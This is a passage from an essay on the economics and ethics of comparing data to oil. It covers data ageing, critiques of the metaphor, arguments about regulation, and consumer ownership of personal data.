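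Ageing has a mixed effect on this advantage. It helps a newcomer, who can ignore ten years of old records and compete using a year of new ones. But the firm with the most users also collects the most new records, which improve its product and can attract more users. Valavi and colleagues therefore warn regulators that in fields where data age quickly, the flow of new data matters more than the stock. Someone who bought a search company's archive would get its old records but not the new ones it collects with every search. The Economist's worry about firms that control the supply of data is more convincing for this flow than for old records.

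### Objections to the metaphor itself

Some critics object to the comparison even where the economics fit. Puschmann and Burgess (2014), in *Metaphors of Big Data*, found that news articles commonly described big data as a natural force to control or a resource to consume. Unlike oil, a record of a hospital visit exists because a person was ill and a clerk chose what to write down. Calling such records a natural resource hides the patient and the clerk, and makes the records seem to belong to whoever collects them first. Stark and Hoffmann (2019), in *Data Is the New What?*, connect such metaphors with professional ethics, because how people who work with data describe it can affect what they think they owe the people it is about.

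This criticism matters in practice. The bias in the American hospital algorithm became clear only when researchers examined the patients' health as well as their bills. Someone who thinks of bills as raw material is less likely to make that check.

New, by contrast, thinks the metaphor leads politicians to restrict companies for bad reasons. If data were like oil, a large collection would look like a cartel, and strong privacy laws would look like a way for people to profit from their data as a landowner profits from a well. He rejects both conclusions, because companies can share data without losing them and having a lot of data rarely keeps competitors out.

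The first of these reasons also supports some regulation. New himself argues that governments should step in when a company withholds data only to reduce competition, as with the airlines. He notes that forcing an oil company to give away its oil would be absurd, but an airline that shares its timetable still has it. His claim about competitors is weaker, since he relies largely on the example of MySpace and does not consider a company that has the largest flow of new data.

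Jones and Tonetti agree with New that data are nonrival, but they draw different conclusions about ownership. New dismisses the idea that people should profit from their data like landowners, while Jones and Tonetti want consumers to own and sell it. Current prices suggest that few people would get rich this way. The start-up Vana has more than a million users who contribute their personal data to shared pools, and Quartz reports that a typical payment is a few dollars. "My data on its own isn't that valuable," said its chief executive, Anna Kazlauskas, though she said a pool from millions of people is valuable. In Jones and Tonetti's model, most of the benefit comes from many firms using the same data, and consumers would receive it as better products rather than as cash, so small payments do not refute their argument.
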